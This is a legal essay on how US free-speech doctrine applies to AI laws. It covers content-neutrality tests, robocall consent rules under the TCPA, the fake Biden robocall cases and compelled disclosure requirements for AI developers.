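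The law in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) favoured some speakers over others because of the content of their speech. Pharmacy records show which drugs each doctor prescribes, and drug companies used them to tailor their sales pitches. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and barred drug companies from using them for marketing, unless the doctor consented. Researchers could still obtain the same records, and the state could use them to urge doctors to prescribe cheaper generic drugs. The Court struck down the law 6 to 3, holding that it disfavoured one kind of speech, marketing, and one group of speakers, drug manufacturers.

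AI laws often exempt broadcasters, news organisations, or satire and parody. A federal court counted the broadcaster exemption in California's AB 2839 against that law. A satire exemption raises a different problem, because someone has to interpret a video to decide whether it is satire. An exemption for technical functions, such as removing background noise or correcting colour, avoids both problems.

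### The justification

A law whose text is neutral can still be content-based if the government adopted it out of disagreement with a message, or cannot justify it without reference to the content of the speech. Judges look for evidence in legislative findings, committee reports and the government's briefs. In *Turner*, the Court accepted that Congress wanted to preserve free television for households without cable. In *Sorrell*, the legislature stated in its findings that drug marketing was one-sided and often conflicted with the state's goals, which confirmed that the law was content-based, as its text already suggested.

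Governments often have more than one reason for a law, and *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) shows how a court can deal with that. A 2024 law in effect banned TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent gave up control. The government argued that China could collect sensitive data on the app's 170 million American users and covertly manipulate what they saw. The second reason sounds much more like a concern about content. The Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent. It assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech, and applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress would have passed the law for the data reason alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the outcome but had "serious reservations" about calling the law content-neutral.

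The law also exempted certain apps devoted to product and travel reviews, and TikTok argued that this made the law content-based on its face. The Court did not decide whether it did, because TikTok was challenging the law as applied to itself. The exemption applied only to the general procedure for designating apps, and the law covered TikTok by name. A court may likewise decline to decide whether an exemption makes a broader AI statute content-based if the company challenging the statute cannot show that the exemption affects its own treatment.

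A neutral reason also cannot depend on how the audience reacts to the speech. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), about a Massachusetts law that kept people away from the entrances of abortion clinics, the Court accepted crowding and blocked doorways as neutral concerns but said that a concern about listeners' reactions would not be neutral. A phone call in an artificial voice interrupts the person who answers whatever the message, so a state can justify a consent rule for such calls without relying on their content. A fake video of a candidate does harm when voters believe it, so a state that relies on that harm has a reason tied to content, even if its statute refers only to technology.

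### Is "made with AI" a method or a kind of content?

Suppose a state barred AI-generated pictures from roadside billboards. An inspector would need to find out how someone made a picture, and the same picture painted by hand would be legal. On its face, this looks like a content-neutral rule about how pictures are made. Two federal appeals courts have reasoned similarly about cameras and recorders, although neither case involved an AI law.

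The first case concerned a Texas law that made it an offence to use a drone to take pictures of a person or private land with intent to conduct surveillance. The law had at least 21 exemptions, including ones for the military and academic research, but none for the press. Photojournalists and press associations challenged it, and a trial judge struck it down in 2022 under strict scrutiny. One of the judge's reasons was that an official had to look at a picture's subject to decide whether the picture was legal.

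Judge Don Willett reversed that decision for the Fifth Circuit in *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (2024), holding that the law depended on how someone took a picture, not on what it showed. A photographer could lawfully take the same picture from a helicopter, a high building or "a really big trampoline". After *City of Austin*, it no longer mattered that someone had to look at the picture to apply the law. The exemptions were permissible under *Turner* because they favoured certain photographers without favouring particular photographs.

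Willett therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which he described as the strictest test that could apply. The closest precedent was a Fifth Circuit decision on wiretapping laws, which restrict speech based on how someone acquired the information. The drone law survived because Texas had a substantial interest in privacy, and because drones are small, quiet and able to see what an ordinary photographer cannot. A separate ban on flying low over prisons, stadiums and similar sites raised no First Amendment issue, since flying a drone is not expression. The ruling rejected only a challenge to the whole law, so a journalist could still contest a particular prosecution.

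The second case, *Project Veritas v. Schmidt*, concerned an Oregon law that generally forbids anyone to record a face-to-face conversation without telling everyone in it. One exception covers recordings made during a felony that endangers life, and another covers open recordings of police officers on duty. Project Veritas, a conservative group that does undercover journalism, wanted to record officials and protesters in secret. A divided three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the law was content-based and invalid on its face (Ikuta, 2023).

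A larger panel of the same court reheard the case and upheld the law, by a vote of 9 to 2 according to the ABA Journal's *Oregon law barring secret audio recordings does not violate First Amendment*. In *Project Veritas v. Michael Schmidt*, Judge Morgan Christen (2025) first held that making these recordings was itself protected speech, since otherwise a government could suppress films by banning celluloid. She then considered the exceptions. The felony exception depends on when someone makes a recording, since the people recorded may be discussing anything. The police exception depends on who takes part in the conversation and, again, not on what they discuss.

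The test that Christen drew from the Supreme Court's cases helps governments, because a rule may take some account of content and remain neutral so long as it does not discriminate by viewpoint or restrict discussion of an entire topic. The Oregon law then passed intermediate scrutiny because it required notice but not consent, served the privacy of conversation, and still let reporters go undercover and describe what they had heard. The choice of test decided the case, because Oregon conceded that its law could not survive strict scrutiny.

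The two dissenting judges thought the police exception made the law content-based. Christen replied that their view would leave Oregon no lawful option, because they would also object if the state failed to protect people who record the police. She added that even if an exception were invalid, a court could remove it and keep the general rule, which predated both exceptions by decades. The same approach could preserve the general rule in an AI statute with many exemptions, depending on the state's severability law.

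Project Veritas (2025) argued in its petition to the Supreme Court that the ruling conflicted with *Reed*, *City of Austin* and decisions of four other appeals courts. The justices declined to hear the case in October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Justices Decline to Hear Project Veritas Challenge of Oregon Law*, 2025). That refusal does not endorse the ruling, which remains binding on federal courts in the western states and only persuasive elsewhere.

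The two rulings support treating "made with AI" as a description of method. Each court looked at how someone captured a picture or a sound, and neither treated the need to examine the result as decisive. The rulings also show that the First Amendment still applies to method rules. A state ban on image generators would restrict a step in making speech, much as the hypothetical ban on celluloid would.

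The comparison is weaker when it comes to the reasons for regulating. A drone or a hidden recorder invades someone's privacy when it is used, even if nobody publishes the result, but generating a picture with AI usually intrudes on nobody at that point. The harms that legislators mention, such as deceived voters or a ruined reputation, come later and depend on what the picture shows. Christen noted that a secret recording can supply the raw material for a deepfake of someone's voice, but she was explaining why Oregon may protect conversations, not considering a rule about deepfakes.

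A state that regulates AI pictures but not identical ones made with ordinary editing software must therefore explain the difference. It could point to cost and speed, since AI lets one person make thousands of convincing fakes in an afternoon. *Turner* allows different treatment of a medium when a special characteristic of that medium justifies it. But in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that only large publications ended up paying. The Court objected that the tax singled out part of the press, even though nothing in it referred to what newspapers printed.

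Most AI statutes add a second condition to the method, typically that the result looks genuine. A rule based on method alone would cover too much, since phone cameras use machine learning to sharpen faces and film studios use it to draw dragons. AB 2839, for example, covers media that someone has digitally created or altered so that a reasonable person would wrongly take it for an authentic record.

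California could argue that authenticity, too, is a matter of origin, because whether a camera recorded the event is a fact outside the video, much as a shop's location is a fact outside the billboard that advertises it. But the statute also depends on what the video makes people believe. An official must decide what the video conveys to a reasonable viewer and then compare that with what happened. A cartoon of the same scene escapes the law because it conveys something different. Falsity is also ordinarily a feature of a statement's content, and the plurality in *Alvarez*, the case about lying over military medals, treated the ban on such lies as content-based.

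The second argument is stronger, though courts have not clearly settled it. A court bound by Ninth Circuit precedent entered judgment against AB 2839 seven months after Christen's opinion. But that case doesn't test the argument on its own, because AB 2839 also singled out candidates, officials and ballots.

### When a law names a modality and is still content-based

The Supreme Court gave the basic example in 2015. A ban on sound trucks, vehicles that broadcast through loudspeakers, regulates a method of delivery. A ban on sound trucks used for political speech is content-based, even if it applies to every party equally, because a driver's liability depends on what the loudspeaker plays.

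One can find a rule's content condition by keeping the technology the same and changing the message. Suppose one person uses the same program to make two equally realistic videos, one of a candidate for governor taking a bribe and the other of a film star doing so. AB 2839 could reach the first video before an election but not the second. It would probably not reach a third video in which the candidate refuses the bribe, since that video would not hurt the candidate. A rule is based on content if its coverage depends on the subject, and on viewpoint if its coverage depends on the slant.

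The check can mislead when the message matters only as evidence of a neutral fact, such as a place, time or method. Changing the words on an Austin billboard could change its legal status, but the rule was neutral because the words mattered only for determining a location. A lawyer who finds that the message makes a difference should then ask whether the rule depends on the message itself or only on a neutral fact it helps establish.

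The table applies the procedure to six phrases like those in AI statutes, treating each phrase as the only trigger and the exemptions as neutral.

| Phrase | Kind of trigger | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial voice on a call | Channel and production | Content-neutral | The rule covers any subject, and an unwanted call is a nuisance whatever it says. |
| AI-generated image | Production and format | Content-neutral on its face | The same image made by hand is exempt. The government's reason may still concern content. |
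| Falsely appears authentic | Mixed | Probably content-based | An official must decide what a viewer would believe and whether it is true. |
| Depicts a candidate | Content | Content-based | The rule singles out speech by its subject. |
| Harms electoral prospects | Content | Viewpoint-based | The rule covers criticism and leaves praise alone. |
| Simulates a human relationship | Interaction, sometimes mixed | Unsettled | The answer depends on whether the definition relies on design features or on what the chatbot talks about. |

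A state could argue that "depicts a candidate" is neutral by comparing it to Oregon's police exception, which depends on who takes part in a conversation and which Christen held to be neutral. But people are candidates only in relation to an election, and a picture of a candidate in the weeks before a vote is nearly always about that election. The phrase is therefore closer to Gilbert's definition of a political sign. A law covering fakes of any identifiable person would be easier to defend as neutral, because it would protect candidates and private citizens alike.

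The relationship phrase is the hardest of the six to place. New York's 2025 law on AI companions defines them partly as systems that remember earlier sessions, ask emotional questions the user did not prompt, and keep up a dialogue about "matters personal to the user". Memory is a design feature, and a regulator could test for it without considering what anyone discussed. Emotional questions and personal matters are closer to subjects of conversation, so the definition contains both modality and content triggers.

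A defender of the New York definition could rely on the solicitation cases. A regulator has to read a chat to see whether the software is acting as a companion, just as an officer has to listen to tell whether someone is asking for money, and a companion may talk about football, grief or politics. A challenger would reply that a simulated relationship consists entirely of words, and that the state is concerned with how those words affect the user, which is the kind of reason that makes a law content-based under *McCullen*. A legislature that wanted a stronger defense could define a companion by memory, unprompted notifications and session length, and leave out the emotional tone of the conversation.

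## Rules on the channel: robocalls and AI voices

Legislators who want a content-neutral AI law can model it on the consent rules for automated telephone calls, which federal appeals courts have reviewed since 1995. The courts have upheld rules that cover recorded calls on any subject and struck down rules that single out particular subjects.

### What the Telephone Consumer Protection Act forbids

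The Act's consent rule is looser for home lines than for mobile phones. According to the text on govinfo, the rule also covers 911 lines and hospital emergency lines.

Congress let the FCC exempt some recorded calls to home lines from the consent requirement, and the FCC has exempted calls with no commercial purpose, which include most political messages and opinion polls. A caller who relies on this exemption may make only three such calls to a line in any 30 days, must say who is calling and must offer an automated way to refuse further calls. A campaign can therefore play a recording to a landline without consent, but it needs consent to play it to a mobile phone. *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down State Ban on Political Robocalls*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the rules for political calls depend on the type of number.

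Anyone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500 or their actual loss, whichever is greater. A judge may triple the award if the caller broke the law wilfully or knowingly. The recipient does not have to show that the message was false or that anyone believed it. A caller who makes 10,000 unlawful calls could owe $5 million in damages, or up to $15 million if the award is tripled.

### Why courts upheld consent rules

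The first major test was *Moser v. FCC*, in which telemarketers challenged the ban on recorded calls to homes. A trial judge in Oregon ruled for them because the restrictions applied to sales calls but not to noncommercial ones. The Ninth Circuit reversed in 1995. It reasoned that Congress had restricted recorded calls on every subject, that the exemption for noncommercial calls came from the FCC, and that the telemarketers had not challenged that exemption. The court therefore reviewed the Act as a content-neutral limit on the manner of speech.

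Under that test, protecting privacy at home was a significant interest, and telemarketers had other ways to reach people, such as using live callers or having a live person introduce a recording and ask permission to play it. Automated calls were cheaper, but the court did not think Congress had to protect the cheapest method. As McConathy recounts in *Telephone Consumer Protection Act* (1996), the same judges had upheld the Act's ban on unsolicited fax advertising five days earlier because junk faxes shift the cost of advertising to the people who receive them.

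Later in 1995 the Eighth Circuit upheld Minnesota's restrictions on automated calls in *Van Bergen v. Minnesota*. The state had recently extended them beyond commercial calls, and the challenger wanted to use automated calls in a political campaign. The case was a harder test than *Moser* because political speech is at the core of what the First Amendment protects. According to the opinion on Justia, the state presented affidavits about numerous complaints and about automated calls that had disrupted hospitals. The court also considered recorded calls more intrusive than live ones because the person called cannot reason with a recording or ask it to stop.

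Minnesota's robocall law exempted schools contacting parents, employers announcing work schedules, and callers who already had a business or personal relationship with the person called. In *Van Bergen*, the Eighth Circuit found these exemptions content-neutral because the people called had in effect agreed to hear from the caller. The Ninth Circuit relied on *Moser* and *Van Bergen* when it upheld California's restrictions in *Bland v. Fessler* the following year.

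*Reed*, the 2015 church-sign case, put those decisions in doubt, since judges now had to examine every exemption for distinctions based on subject. In *Patriotic Veterans v. Zoeller* (2017), a veterans' group that wanted to send recorded political messages to people in Indiana challenged the state's robocall law, whose exemptions resembled Minnesota's. Judge Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit upheld the law because the exemptions depended on who was calling whom, and a caller with permission could say anything. He also thought unwanted calls were obviously harmful, since each one takes some of a person's time and attention.

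Minnesota's law returned to court the same year in *Gresham v. Swanson*. The state had added an exemption for charities seeking donated clothing for disabled veterans, which plainly depended on what the caller said. A political consultant argued that this exemption made the whole law content-based. The Eighth Circuit refused to block the law because a court could remove the exemption and keep the rest. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly about California's statute (the ruling is on FindLaw). It said that even if *Bland* were no longer good law, the suspect exemptions would be removed and the challengers would still need permission to make their calls.

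### Laws that named their subjects

South Carolina's law restricted recorded calls only if they sold something or were political. Police arrested Robert Cahaly, a political consultant, over recorded calls that asked voters in several state legislative districts about Nancy Pelosi. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and he sued.

In *Cahaly v. LaRosa* (2015), the Fourth Circuit applied *Reed* and struck down the law under strict scrutiny. The court assumed that protecting residential privacy was a compelling interest, but found that the state could have limited the hours for calls, required callers to identify themselves, or relied on do-not-call lists. The law also did little for privacy, because it allowed unlimited recorded calls on subjects other than sales and politics.

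The Ninth Circuit struck down Montana's law for the same reason in *Victory Processing v. Fox* (2019). The law restricted automated calls made for five purposes, including selling goods, gathering data and promoting a political campaign. The court accepted that protecting privacy was a compelling interest, but held that the state had not shown that calls on those five subjects disturbed people more than other calls did. It distinguished its earlier decisions, including *Moser*, because they concerned statutes that "regulate the method rather than the content of robocalls".

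The challengers in *Van Bergen* and *Victory Processing* both wanted to send recorded political messages to strangers. Minnesota could prohibit such calls because its law covered nearly every recorded call to a stranger, but Montana could not, even though its law restricted recordings only for certain purposes. A state that drafts a rule against AI-generated calls is therefore legally safer covering all of them than only the kinds that voters complain about.

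### *Barr* and the price of an exemption

In 2015 Congress amended the federal Act to allow automated calls to mobile phones without consent if their only purpose was to collect a debt owed to or guaranteed by the United States, such as a student loan. The American Association of Political Consultants, whose members wanted to call mobile phones about candidates and issues, sued. It argued that the exception made the whole ban on such calls content-based and unconstitutional.

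In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed that the government-debt exception made the ban content-based because, as Courthouse News reported, the law favoured "speech made for collecting government debt over political and other speech". The government conceded that the exception could not survive strict scrutiny, and the Court removed it but kept the ban. Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Invalidates TCPA Government Debt Exception* reports that six justices found the exception invalid and seven found it severable from the rest of the law.

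Kavanaugh chose that remedy partly because the communications statute that contains the Act has a severability clause and the ban had operated without the exception for more than two decades. He also rejected the consultants' argument that letting debt collectors call showed Congress no longer cared much about privacy, because he thought the exception was too narrow to support that conclusion.

Justice Neil Gorsuch objected that the consultants had proved a First Amendment violation but gained no right to speak, because the Court had only taken away the debt collectors' right to call. He would have barred the government from enforcing the ban against the consultants. Someone who successfully challenges an AI law may likewise remain under the same restriction if the law's only flaw is a severable exemption, and the restriction would then also cover the speakers who had been exempt.

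The remedy also affects liability for past robocalls. Some callers claimed that nobody could be liable for robocalls made between 2015 and 2020, when the unconstitutional exception was in the statute. The Sixth Circuit rejected that defence in *Lindenbaum v. Realgy* (2021).

The content distinction could be severed because it was in an exception to a general ban. In South Carolina and Montana, the bans themselves covered only listed subjects, so removing the list would have left nothing to enforce.

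A telemarketer could make the same attack on the FCC's exemption for noncommercial calls to landlines, arguing that it favours political speech over advertising. The telemarketers in *Moser* never challenged that exemption. Courts give commercial speech less protection, so the argument would be harder to win than the one in *Barr*. If it succeeded, a court might require political callers to get consent too.

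### Does an AI voice count as artificial?

In February 2024, the FCC ruled unanimously that the TCPA's restrictions on artificial or prerecorded voices apply to AI-generated voices. The ruling put AI voices under the existing consent rules, according to Wiley's *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), although some headlines announced that it had made them illegal in robocalls. A company may use an AI voice to call people who have agreed to receive such calls. The restrictions apply even when a live agent controls the voice so that the agent seems to be speaking, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024).

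The ruling matters most for software that talks with people in real time. A live conversation is not a recording, so the law covers it only if the voice is artificial. An AI-generated message played to thousands of phones already counted as "prerecorded".

Courts no longer have to accept the FCC's reading. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a dispute over unsolicited faxes, the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 that federal trial judges hearing lawsuits under the Act must interpret the statute independently. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That District Courts Are Not Bound By Agency Interpretations* (2025) quotes Kavanaugh's opinion, under which judges can assess for themselves "whether an agency's interpretation of the relevant statute is correct". SCOTUSblog notes that they must still give the agency's view appropriate respect.

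The decision has already changed results in other disputes under the Act. In July 2025 a federal judge in Illinois held that a text message is not a "telephone call" under the Act's do-not-call provisions, although the FCC had long treated it as one. Other judges have disagreed. A defendant could now argue that Congress in 1991 meant only the robotic voices of the time. That argument seems weak, because a software-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word, however human it sounds. A live agent who uses software to modify their own voice, for instance to change an accent, is a closer case, because a judge might decide that a person is still speaking.

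The FCC has also proposed making callers disclose an AI-generated voice at the start of a call. Jessica Rosenworcel, then its chairwoman, described the proposal in a statement attached to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) against a political consultant. California already requires a similar disclosure before certain automated calls play a recording with an AI voice.

Scripps News reported in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) that in October 2026 the FCC was considering a conservative group's request to loosen the rules on political robocalls, including those with AI voices, before the midterm elections. An exemption for political calls alone would favour speech on one subject, so it could face the same argument that defeated the government-debt exception.

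### The fake Biden call in New Hampshire

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people received a call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. The voice told them to "save your vote for the November election" and said voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump. People who vote in a primary can also vote in November.

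Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and included "malarkey", a word Biden often uses. According to the *Forfeiture Order*, an acquaintance received $150 to make the voice with software from ElevenLabs. A calling company placed 9,581 calls in one evening. At Kramer's direction, the caller ID showed a number linked to Kathleen Sullivan, a former state Democratic chair who was leading a campaign to write in Biden's name. Confused recipients called her.

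#### The fine

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID. The Truth in Caller ID Act forbids sending misleading caller information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC started with a base penalty of $1,000 a call, doubled it because his conduct was intentional and egregious, and multiplied it by the 3,000 calls its staff had verified.

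Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) points out that the FCC did not accuse Kramer of breaking the rules on artificial voices. The *Forfeiture Order* states that a caller ID violation does not depend on what the call says, but the FCC still used the cloned voice and the false advice about voting as evidence that Kramer meant to defraud people. Enforcing a rule with a neutral trigger can therefore involve the message, because the message helps prove intent.

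Lingo Telecom, which had put many of the calls onto the network and wrongly vouched for the caller's number, paid $1 million. Kramer has refused to pay his fine, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's system of fines in a case about AT&T and Verizon (Birle, *Supreme Court upholds FCC's ability to penalize AT&T and Verizon*, 2026). The ruling removes one possible objection to Kramer's fine, but the Justice Department may still have to sue him to collect it.

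#### The criminal trial

New Hampshire tried Kramer on 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. He admitted making the calls and testified that he wanted to warn people about AI. In June 2025 the jury acquitted him on every count, as NHPR reported in *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

His defence attacked the election-related elements of the offences. He argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it. He also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, because the recording never gave Biden's name and Biden had not entered the primary. The jury gave no reasons, so the verdict does not show which argument it accepted. Neither argument would have mattered under a rule that required proof only that someone had played a recording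 to a phone without consent.

#### The civil case

The League of Women Voters and three voters sued Kramer and the companies that had carried the calls. Two of the companies asked the court to dismiss the claim under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. They pointed out that political calls to landlines do not need consent, and all three voters had received the call on a landline.

Judge Steven McAuliffe of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire refused in March 2025, in *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer*. He did not decide whether the calls qualified for the exemption, because even exempt calls must offer a working way to opt out, and this one had told people to ring Sullivan. He described the injury in the same terms as the older cases, saying the calls had reached the voters at home around dinner time and intruded on their private lives. It made no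 difference that all three had recognised the call as fake and voted anyway.

The companies settled, and Kramer never appeared in court. In October 2025 Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire recommended judgment against him on every claim. She explained that the acquittal did not protect him, because a civil plaintiff needs less proof than a prosecutor. Each voter was entitled to $500 under the federal Act and $2,000 under two state laws on political calls. She tripled each voter's total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted wilfully. The district court approved her recommendation in November, and Kramer has said he will not pay.

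The judgment also bars Kramer from certain conduct nationwide, such as using an automatic dialling system for election calls that carry a manipulated recording of someone's voice without that person's consent. The order mentions elections and false speech, but it binds only Kramer and followed a finding of liability, unlike a statute that restricts everyone in advance.

Each rule that the authorities and plaintiffs used had a different trigger.

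| Rule | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Truth in Caller ID Act | False caller ID, with intent to defraud or harm | $6 million fine against Kramer, unpaid |
| FCC rules on authenticating callers | A phone company vouching for a number without proper checks | $1 million payment by Lingo |
| Telephone Consumer Protection Act | Artificial or recorded voice without consent, or without an opt-out where consent is unnecessary | Default judgment, $500 a voter before tripling |
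| New Hampshire laws on political calls | Missing sponsor details, or a false origin for the call | Default judgment, $2,000 a voter before tripling |
| Voting Rights Act | Intimidating, threatening or coercing voters | Default judgment and part of the injunction |
| New Hampshire criminal law | Voter suppression or impersonating a candidate | Acquittal on all counts |

The judgment is a weak precedent, though the League of Women Voters called it a "critical precedent". Kramer did not defend himself, so he raised no First Amendment defence and the court took the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true. Saint-Marc also assumed without deciding that private plaintiffs can sue under the section of the Voting Rights Act at issue.

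The case also shows the limits of the consent rule for AI voices. If Kramer had identified himself, shown his own number and provided a working opt-out, the federal Act would probably have allowed him to play the fake voice to landlines without permission. He would have needed consent to call mobile phones, which most American adults now use instead of a landline. The consent rule would have applied equally to a truthful recording that told people where to vote, but not to the fake if Kramer had posted it online.

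### Does the reasoning extend to chatbots?

In a long line of decisions, courts have upheld restrictions on robocalls because of what an unwanted phone call does to the person who receives it. Lawyers defending other AI laws will want to cite these decisions because the restricted speech was delivered by a machine, but that was not why the courts upheld the restrictions.

A ringing phone interrupts people at home, and they usually cannot tell whether the call matters until they answer. The Supreme Court has long let people refuse communications at home. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), it upheld a law that let a household order a mailer to stop sending it advertisements. The Court stressed that the householder, not an official, decided which mail was unwelcome. Under consent rules for robocalls, the state likewise does not choose which messages people may hear.

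Someone who asks a chatbot a question has already chosen to receive an answer. Requiring consent first would add nothing, and a rule against answering would override the user's decision. Since a state could not defend such a rule as protection against intrusion, it would have to argue that the answer might mislead the user or encourage an unhealthy attachment. Those reasons concern the effect of speech on its audience, so the state would risk strict scrutiny under *McCullen*, the abortion-clinic case.

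The other reasons in the robocall cases fit chatbots no better. Some early dialling machines kept a line busy after the person hung up, which could stop a household from calling an ambulance, but a chatbot conversation does not block anyone's phone. Junk faxes used up the recipient's paper, whereas people who pay for a chatbot choose to do so. A customer who rings a bank and reaches an AI agent has also started the conversation, and the Act covers only calls made to the recipient.

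Even for phone calls, AI weakens one argument for restriction. The court in *Van Bergen* worried that nobody can reason with a recording, but a conversational program can answer questions and take a request not to call again. A challenger could say that such a call is no more intrusive than one from a human. The government could reply that one campaign can now hold thousands of conversations at once, so people would receive far more unwanted calls. That reply would probably succeed, since intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive means and the phone interrupts people just as much whether a human or a program is calling.

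The FCC's own explanation of its AI ruling is less helpful to the government because it focuses on deception, which depends on what listeners believe. The FCC stressed that a cloned voice can persuade people that a relative or another trusted person needs something from them. In court, the government would do better to rely on the privacy reasons Congress gave in 1991, which apply equally to a cloned voice and an obviously robotic one.

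The robocall cases are most relevant to AI products that contact users first. A companion app might call a user who has not opened it for a week, or an agent might make unsolicited voice calls through a messaging service. A state could require consent for all such calls, whatever their subject, and defend the rule much as Minnesota and Indiana defended theirs. Written notifications would be harder to restrict. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on mailing unsolicited advertisements for contraceptives, partly because people could throw them away. A phone user can dismiss a notification as easily, or turn notifications off.

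## Making companies publish facts about their models

Unlike robocall rules, which limit what callers may do, some AI laws compel companies to speak. California makes developers describe the data they used to train their models, and California, New York and Illinois make the largest developers publish plans for preventing catastrophes. These laws dictate the topics a company must write about, so they are not modality rules, even though they don't limit what a model may say.

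In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina requirement that paid fundraisers tell potential donors what share of their past collections had gone to charity. The Court reasoned that making people say something they would otherwise leave out changes the content of their speech. Courts therefore start with strict scrutiny when they review a disclosure law, and a state usually tries to avoid it by showing that the required statement is commercial speech.

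### Two disputes about commercial speech

Judges disagree about how far commercial speech extends. The Supreme Court has usually defined it as speech that does no more than propose a transaction, as an advertisement does, but a web page listing a developer's datasets offers nothing for sale. For statements that a law compels, the Ninth Circuit uses a wider definition that covers information about an actual or potential transaction. A list of datasets might provide that, as a list of ingredients does.

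The Fifth Circuit may have gone further in a case about Texas's App Store Accountability Act. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Paxton* (2026), the court classified app stores as engaging solely in commercial speech when it let Texas enforce the law during an appeal. The foundation, which litigates for business interests, opposed that ruling. The Supreme Court left the ruling in place in July 2026 with a one-sentence order.

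Once a required statement counts as commercial, judges also disagree about which test to apply. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three positions:

- *Zauderer* covers commercial statements that the law compels, and *Central Hudson* covers commercial speech that the law restricts. A state may then require uncontroversial facts for many purposes, not only to prevent deception.
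- *Zauderer* is an exception to *Central Hudson*. A disclosure that does not qualify for the exception can still pass the stricter test, and some judges uphold a law under *Central Hudson* without deciding whether *Zauderer* applies.
- *Zauderer* covers only disclosures that correct misleading commercial speech. This is a minority view, but companies now press it often.

Most disclosure laws survive under *Zauderer*, while *Central Hudson* is harder to satisfy.

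### From lawyers' fees to phone radiation

In *Zauderer*, Ohio was correcting a lawyer's offer that could mislead clients. The Court reasoned that the Constitution protects advertising mainly because the information is useful to consumers, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in leaving facts out. States can argue that this reasoning applies to facts about any product. Companies reply that the lawyer had already chosen to advertise.

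*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), known as *NIFLA*, concerned crisis pregnancy centres, which generally oppose abortion. California made licensed centres post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* did not cover the notice because the notice described the state's services instead of the centres' own, and because abortion was "anything but" an uncontroversial topic.

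Unlicensed centres had to announce that they had no licence. The Court did not decide whether *Zauderer* covered that notice. It struck the notice down because California had shown only a hypothetical harm and the notice would have drowned out the centres' own messages. For example, a centre's billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages. The majority added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

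In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the Ninth Circuit applied *NIFLA* to a consumer product. Berkeley, California, required phone shops to tell customers that carrying a switched-on phone in a pocket might expose them to more radio-frequency radiation than federal guidelines allow. The court upheld the notice under *Zauderer*, holding that a city may require a disclosure even if nobody has deceived anyone, so long as its interest is more than trivial. It found that the notice was literally true and, despite disagreement about the dangers of radiation, did not make shops "take sides in a heated political controversy". A trial judge later held that federal law displaced the ordinance, a ruling that did not rest on the First Amendment.

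Later Ninth Circuit panels took a wider view of what is controversial. They ruled against cancer warnings that California required for acrylamide, a chemical that forms when some foods cook, and for the weedkiller glyphosate. Scientists disagreed about the cancer risk in both cases, though neither topic was a heated political issue. Those rulings could matter more for AI than *NIFLA*, since researchers disagree sharply about how dangerous advanced models are.

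Sokhansanj and Arnold see an informal pattern in these cases. Judges are more cautious about a required statement that suggests a product is harmful or undercuts the seller's message than about one that tells users how a product works. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) wants courts to turn part of that pattern into a rule. In an August brief, it argued that a government-required statement is controversial whenever it works against the sale the company is proposing. Under that rule, many ordinary safety warnings would lose the protection of *Zauderer*, though *NIFLA* suggests that courts would still allow the long-established ones.

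### When a state asks for opinions

Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 are the best precedents for a company that objects to an AI disclosure law. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned California's AB 587, which required large social media companies to report regularly to the state attorney general on their terms of service and content moderation. The reports, which the state would publish, had to cover whether and how a company defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. X, formerly Twitter, sued. The trial judge upheld the law under *Zauderer*, but the appeals court held that the reports on those categories were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked that part of the law.

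The court said that a company's existing terms of service might be commercial speech, but the state's report required a company to describe its practices in the state's categories and so reveal its views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". A platform that had never defined "misinformation" would have had to say so publicly, which would itself be taking a position in the debate.

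*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) concerned California's Age-Appropriate Design Code; a later case of the same name concerned a different California law, on personalised feeds. Before launching a new feature, online businesses that children were likely to use had to write a report on whether its design could expose children to harmful content or other dangers, then plan how to reduce the risk. The Ninth Circuit held that this made companies "opine on and mitigate" the risk of harmful content, and that such opinions were not commercial speech. It applied strict scrutiny and kept the reporting duty blocked. Companies had to give the reports to the attorney general on request, but the law kept them confidential. A state therefore cannot avoid strict scrutiny just by keeping a compelled opinion out of public view.

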